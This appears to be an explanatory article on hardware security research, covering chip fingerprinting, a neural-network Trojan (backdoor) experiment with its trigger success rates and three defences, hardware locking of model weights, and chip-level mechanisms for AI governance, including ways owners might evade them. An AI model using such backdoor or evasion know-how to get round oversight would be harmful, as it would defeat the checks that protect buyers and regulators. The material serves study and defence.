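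A good PUF produces the same output each time on one chip, and ideally the outputs of any two chips differ in about half their bits. If the layout itself makes one loop faster, the resulting bit is the same on most chips and does little to identify them.

Forte and Srivastava worked on this second requirement by changing how the foundry prints the circuit. Foundries project patterns onto silicon with light, which blurs features smaller than its wavelength. To compensate, software distorts the pattern in advance, a step called optical proximity correction. The correction is normally used to make chips match the design, and therefore each other, but Forte and Srivastava adapted it for PUFs to make chips differ more. Srivastava's CV lists a 2012 paper on the idea at the Design Automation Conference, where it was a best paper candidate, and a fuller journal version in 2013.

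In 2016 Yuntao Liu, Yang Xie, Bao and Srivastava also published an attack on PUFs, framed as an optimisation problem. The general weakness is clearest in a PUF that races two signals through a series of switches, which are set by an input called a challenge. A version with 64 switches accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, far too many to record. But in the standard model the winner depends on only 65 numbers, which describe the delays in that particular chip. Each recorded answer rules out some values of those numbers, and after enough answers an attacker can estimate them and predict the rest. The attacker can then imitate the chip in software, though not clone it physically. A PUF that only produces a key for use inside the chip is less exposed, because outsiders do not see its answers.

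### Neural Trojans

The group then applied the idea of a Trojan to AI. Training a neural network takes a lot of computation, so many companies use networks that someone else has trained. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, pointed out that the seller could train in a hidden function. For example, a face-recognition network for a door lock could work properly for authorised people but also admit a spy. The buyer would miss this when testing the network on the faces it was supposed to recognise. Unlike a chip designer, the buyer has no clean original for comparison, and an occasional mistake would not necessarily seem suspicious because neural networks normally make some.

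They demonstrated the attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, with about 238,000 connection weights. They trained it on 60,000 ordinary images plus 864 images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts, which served as the trigger. They made ten infected networks, each trained to read a printed 4 as a different digit. In one, that digit was 4 itself, so the Trojan did no harm. On average, the trigger worked 99.2% of the time. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a clean network, a difference too small for a buyer to notice.

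Liu and his co-authors tested three defences:

| Defence | Effect on the Trojan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject unusual inputs | Caught 99.8% of triggers | Rejected 12.2% of genuine digits |
| Train the network further on clean data | Trigger success fell to 5.9% | About 2 points of accuracy |
| Rebuild each input before the network sees it | Disabled 90.2% of triggers | 2.36 points of accuracy |

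For the first defence, they trained ten decision trees, one for each digit, and rejected any image that none of them recognised. Support vector machines did worse, catching 72.6% of triggers. The second defence needed 12,000 labelled images, a fifth of the original number, and a network whose weights the buyer can change. In the third, an autoencoder compresses each image and reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained only on handwritten digits, so it distorts printed ones, often so much that they no longer trigger the Trojan. This defence treats the network as a black box, so it suits a buyer who cannot see the weights.

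All three defences benefited from a trigger that looked quite different from normal inputs. An attacker could choose a subtler one, and the paper did not test attackers who knew about the defences. Five years later, *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) still called the problem serious and detection difficult, although more papers were appearing each year. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) uses logic locking to attack the networks that run on locked chips, so attackers may not need to control the training.

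### Tying a model to its hardware

While buyers worry about what a seller has put into a network, sellers worry about theft, because anyone who copies a trained network's weights can normally run it on any suitable machine. At the 2020 Design Automation Conference, Abhishek Chakraborty, Ankit Mondal and Srivastava proposed a kind of logic locking for models, in which the weights produce useful results only on a chip that holds a secret key. *Older and Wiser* (2024) describes the scheme as locking individual neurons by modifying the units that multiply and add numbers in an AI accelerator, with the key stored on the chip.

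In a simplified example, a neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, and a key bit of 1 makes the chip reverse the sign of that sum.

1. The owner chooses a secret key and trains the network with those reversals in place, so the weights adjust to them.
2. The owner distributes the weights openly but puts the key only into authorised chips.
3. On an authorised chip, the same reversals take place as in training and the network works as intended.
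4. On any other chip the sums keep their original sign. If a neuron should pass on −3, it passes on +3 instead, and the errors build up from layer to layer until the answers are of little use.

In standard logic locking, a wrong key makes the circuit malfunction, whereas in this scheme an ordinary chip works normally but runs the stolen network incorrectly. Wrong keys in Anti-SAT hardly ever cause errors. This scheme avoids that weakness because a neuron's sign affects the output for almost every input.

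The protection depends on keeping the key inside the chip. If many chips share one key, a thief who extracts it from any of them can run the model anywhere. A thief with some training data could also continue training the stolen weights on ordinary hardware until they work without the key. Liu and colleagues had used this technique to remove Trojans.

Researchers have kept looking for ways to bind models to hardware. *Older and Wiser* proposes using the natural ageing of transistors to make authorised chips operate differently from others without changing their arithmetic units. It reports that the approach works on several kinds of network, including newer image-recognition models.

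## From chip security to AI governance

Tying a neural network to authorised chips lets its owner decide who can run it. Some proposals for AI governance would give regulators similar control over the chips themselves, and Srivastava came to these proposals from hardware security. In August 2022 the Institute for Systems Research (ISR) announced that he and Swarup Bhunia of the University of Florida would moderate the panel "Hardware Assurance for AI: Friend or Foe?". The speakers came from Synopsys, Microsoft, Sandia National Laboratories and the research arms of the US Air Force and Navy. Their subjects were how AI could help engineers find flaws in chips, and how attackers might manipulate AI hardware or extract information from it. The announcement does not mention using chips to oversee AI developers.

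The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, held a workshop on this in August 2024 for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) based *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* on the discussions. Srivastava, one of the ten authors, probably attended, since they separately thank ten participants who could not help with the writing. The work was presented in a ten-minute spotlight talk on 19 July 2025, at a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The programme lists all ten authors but does not identify the speaker.

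An asterisk marks Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and Will Hodgkins as equal contributors. James Petrie and Vincent Immler follow. The last five names, from Aysu to Srivastava, are in alphabetical order, so Srivastava's last place doesn't mark him as the senior researcher who supervised the work, as it would in many scientific papers. The report credits no section to an individual. It cites earlier work by Kulp, Petrie, Immler, Shivam Bhasin and Stjepan Picek, but none by Srivastava. His author note lists him as director of the Institute for Systems Research, a post he had already left.

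### Why chips

O'Gara and colleagues observe that AI developers have made rapid progress largely by using more computation. The amount used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. Few firms can produce the most advanced chips. Nvidia leads in design and TSMC in manufacturing, while ASML is a main supplier of chipmaking equipment. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them could leave almost all other computing unaffected.

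A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function built into AI hardware or its firmware that verifies or enforces a rule about how the hardware is used. The hardware can include AI accelerators, network cards and switches. The ten authors want researchers to develop HEMs early, because hardware takes years to change, and want governments and AI companies to decide later whether to use them. They describe four such mechanisms.

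### Counting, connecting and licensing

In verifiable training and inference, a chip measures its own work by counting clock cycles or arithmetic operations, then signs the result with a private key. A regulator can use the matching public key to confirm that this signed measurement, called an attestation, came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. More ambitious versions would let a developer prove that it had run a safety test or avoided a certain dataset without showing anyone the model. They would use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's operator.

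A count is useful only if it covers every chip. Suppose 20,000 accelerators each average 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 116 days. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report at that level. A developer who declared only half the chips would appear to have used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and to be exempt.

Verifiable cluster configuration addresses this by showing which chips worked together, and it could also limit how many can do so. In one version, each chip can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in a fixed group. A drawback is that chips in large clusters often fail and need replacing. In another version, chips check one another's identities before communicating, and a regulator can raise or lower the maximum number. Encrypting the traffic between chips would help enforce a limit, because chips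 without the right keys could not join. It would also protect the model from theft.

Offline licensing goes further, because it can stop a chip from working:

1. A licence provider issues a digital licence for a set amount of work and signs it with a private key.
2. The chip checks the signature, using a public key in memory that its owner cannot change.
3. It also checks that the licence carries its own device number and has a higher serial number than the last one, so that the owner cannot reuse a licence or share it between chips.
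4. A meter counts down the permitted work. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

A licence for 3.9 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles would last about 30 days of continuous use on a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz. Unlike the key in logic locking, a licence has to be renewed. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

### Locating a chip by timing

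US export controls bar the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them. Location verification would help the authorities find out where a chip has gone. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures the delay. No signal can outrun light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) / 2.

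Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

More servers narrow the area. Suppose a second server, 1,400 km from the first, gets its reply in 6 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 600 km of that server. The chip must then be where the two circles overlap, an area about 200 km wide and 740 km long. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually closer than these limits. Some methods instead estimate distance from typical network delays, which gives a smaller area but less certainty.

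An owner who delays the replies only makes the chip seem farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators then assume the worst. A connection faster than the regulator expects is a more serious problem because it makes the chip seem closer. Repeated measurements from many servers would make a faster connection harder to exploit. The method also fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key, since another device could then answer in the chip's place.

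In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed location verification in *Tracking AI Chips*. They favour timed messages over other ways of locating chips remotely, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They expect such a system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. But they think its shortcomings have received too little attention and that it could not replace investigators.

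### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. The ratings come from published research and not from new tests. Those closest to the proposals in the 2025 report are:

| Function | Rating |
|---|---|
| Recognising AI training from data-centre measurements | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
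| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Attesting to a workload through a TEE | Needs research and development |
| Limiting connections between chips | Near-term for data-centre equipment, speculative inside the chip |
| Locating a chip by timing | Near-term in software, needs research for strong tamper resistance |
| Licences that the chip itself enforces | Need research and development |

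The first rating rests partly on software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody had systematically tested it on users who were trying to disguise their work. Limits on connections may also lose their value as developers learn to train models across distant sites. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters that way over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether the approach can scale to the largest models.

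Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least developed. A domestic regulator can inspect records and punish companies that lie, but rival states would want evidence that does not depend on each other's honesty.

### Securing a chip against its owner

Most chip security protects a user from outsiders, but a HEM has to withstand the user, who may be a government and may keep the chip in a laboratory for years. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that existing TEEs, counters and secure memory were designed for easier conditions. Microscopes that can image a chip's circuitry and ion beams that can alter it are also getting cheaper. Much research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so any sealed enclosure has to let the heat out.

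Logic locking has given researchers some experience with hostile owners, and the fate of Anti-SAT is a reason for caution.

The 2025 report distinguishes several levels of protection. A tamper-proof chip would withstand every relevant attacker, while a tamper-resistant one would withstand only those with limited budgets. A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector see that someone has interfered with it, and a tamper-respondent one reacts to interference, for example by deleting its keys. O'Gara and colleagues recommend combining defences so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

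PUFs, which Srivastava studied as a way to identify chips, can also take the form of a protective enclosure. Sensors measure tiny variations in the enclosure, and the measurements are used to generate a key that encrypts the secrets inside. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the key. This protection works even without power, whereas a system that constantly monitors for tampering needs a battery when the power is off. Immler worked on such an envelope in 2018.

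False alarms could trigger automatic responses. If each chip in a 20,000-chip cluster gave one false alarm every ten years, the operator would get more than five a day. An alarm that permanently disabled a chip would therefore have to be extremely reliable.

Ansari answers the objection by distinguishing between kinds of attacker. Companies avoiding a rule would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware and secure start-up can address. Well-funded groups might attack some chips physically, so the protection has to make cheating cost more than complying. A government could probably defeat any single chip, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. It would do better to corrupt the design or manufacture of a whole production run, and Srivastava has studied how to defend against such Trojans. Ansari therefore recommends that protections against governments aim to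 reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors do. This is more realistic than making a chip tamper-proof, but somebody must have the right to inspect the chips.

Some published designs may still underestimate how many transistors they need. Petrie has proposed spreading 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against side channels and deliberate disruption.

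### Reporting without surveillance

In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities access them. Privacy fears and technical flaws kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as a warning that the public may reject similar schemes. They also note that a regulator with extensive data about AI companies, or the power to stop their chips, would be a target for hackers and could abuse its position.

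Nvidia drew a stronger conclusion from the same history. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, David Reber Jr. wrote for the company that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He objected in particular to controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia argues that such controls create single points of failure, but it accepts optional software that the user controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had just summoned the company's executives over suspected tracking functions in the H20 chip, while US legislators were proposing to require tracking.

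The safeguards in the 2025 report meet part of this objection. The report proposes exempting gaming processors and other low-risk hardware, collecting only specified data, and ideally sharing nothing without the owner's knowledge and consent. It also suggests publishing the design of each mechanism so that developers can check what it does. Laws could limit who sees the data, and chips could reject changes to the rules unless several countries had approved them.

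They also suggest having chips enforce agreed rules themselves, so that less information leaves the data centre. That would improve privacy, but Nvidia opposes this kind of built-in control. Location checks and signed reports raise a smaller problem, because they don't require the power to switch anything off. Remote disablement also worries governments of countries that import chips, since it could give the United States control over their computing. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed sharing that power among countries but have not worked out a detailed design.

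### The chips already in use

Every month manufacturers sell more accelerators without these mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work began at the end of 2026, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By that time more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and the few firms that now dominate the market would have less power to set conditions.

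O'Gara and colleagues share the concern and favour mechanisms that can be added to existing chips through new firmware. They assume that an accelerator lasts about three years, so unmodified chips would lose importance fairly quickly once better-protected ones were on sale. This turnover would not, however, shorten the years of development.

Location verification could arrive much sooner, and US legislators have focused on it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia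 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The permitted methods include timed messages and periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that owners could move chips before an expected inspection, and wants random or short-notice visits. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support on 3 December 2026 for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Committee members wanted to include them in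 the annual defence bill.

### Counting compute when models need less of it

Compute thresholds assume that the most capable models need the most computation to train. O'Gara and colleagues support this assumption with a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others. Kaplan and McCandlish now work at the AI company Anthropic, and in December 2026 they gave reasons to trust the thresholds less. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art.

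McCandlish explained that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He warned that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, the figure the European Union's AI Act already uses. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

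A lower threshold makes monitoring harder. The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach 10²⁵ operations in less than 12 days, and a cluster of 2,000 chips would take 116 days. A regulator would have to watch much smaller clusters, which weakens the assurance that monitoring would affect only a few companies. Developers can also keep the reported total low by improving a model after its main training run or by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

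In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and Nesov suspects that the strongest ones used more computation. O'Gara and colleagues had already written that many of their proposals would no longer suffice if people could train dangerous models on consumer devices, and they recommended reviewing the rules at least once a year.

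The objection applies mainly to compute accounting and limits on cluster size. Location verification can still reveal a smuggled chip, however efficiently its new owner trains models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan discusses limits based on another measure of progress, how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This measure excludes what the model learns later, through reinforcement learning.

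Counting compute could also help slow AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company account for all its computing time and report what share goes to making AI more capable. In their example, slowing development would mean cutting that share from 66% to 20%. They think the basic version, which relies on companies' own logs, is too easy to cheat, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. Signed readings from the chips could help with those checks if the chips' owner could not tamper with the meters.
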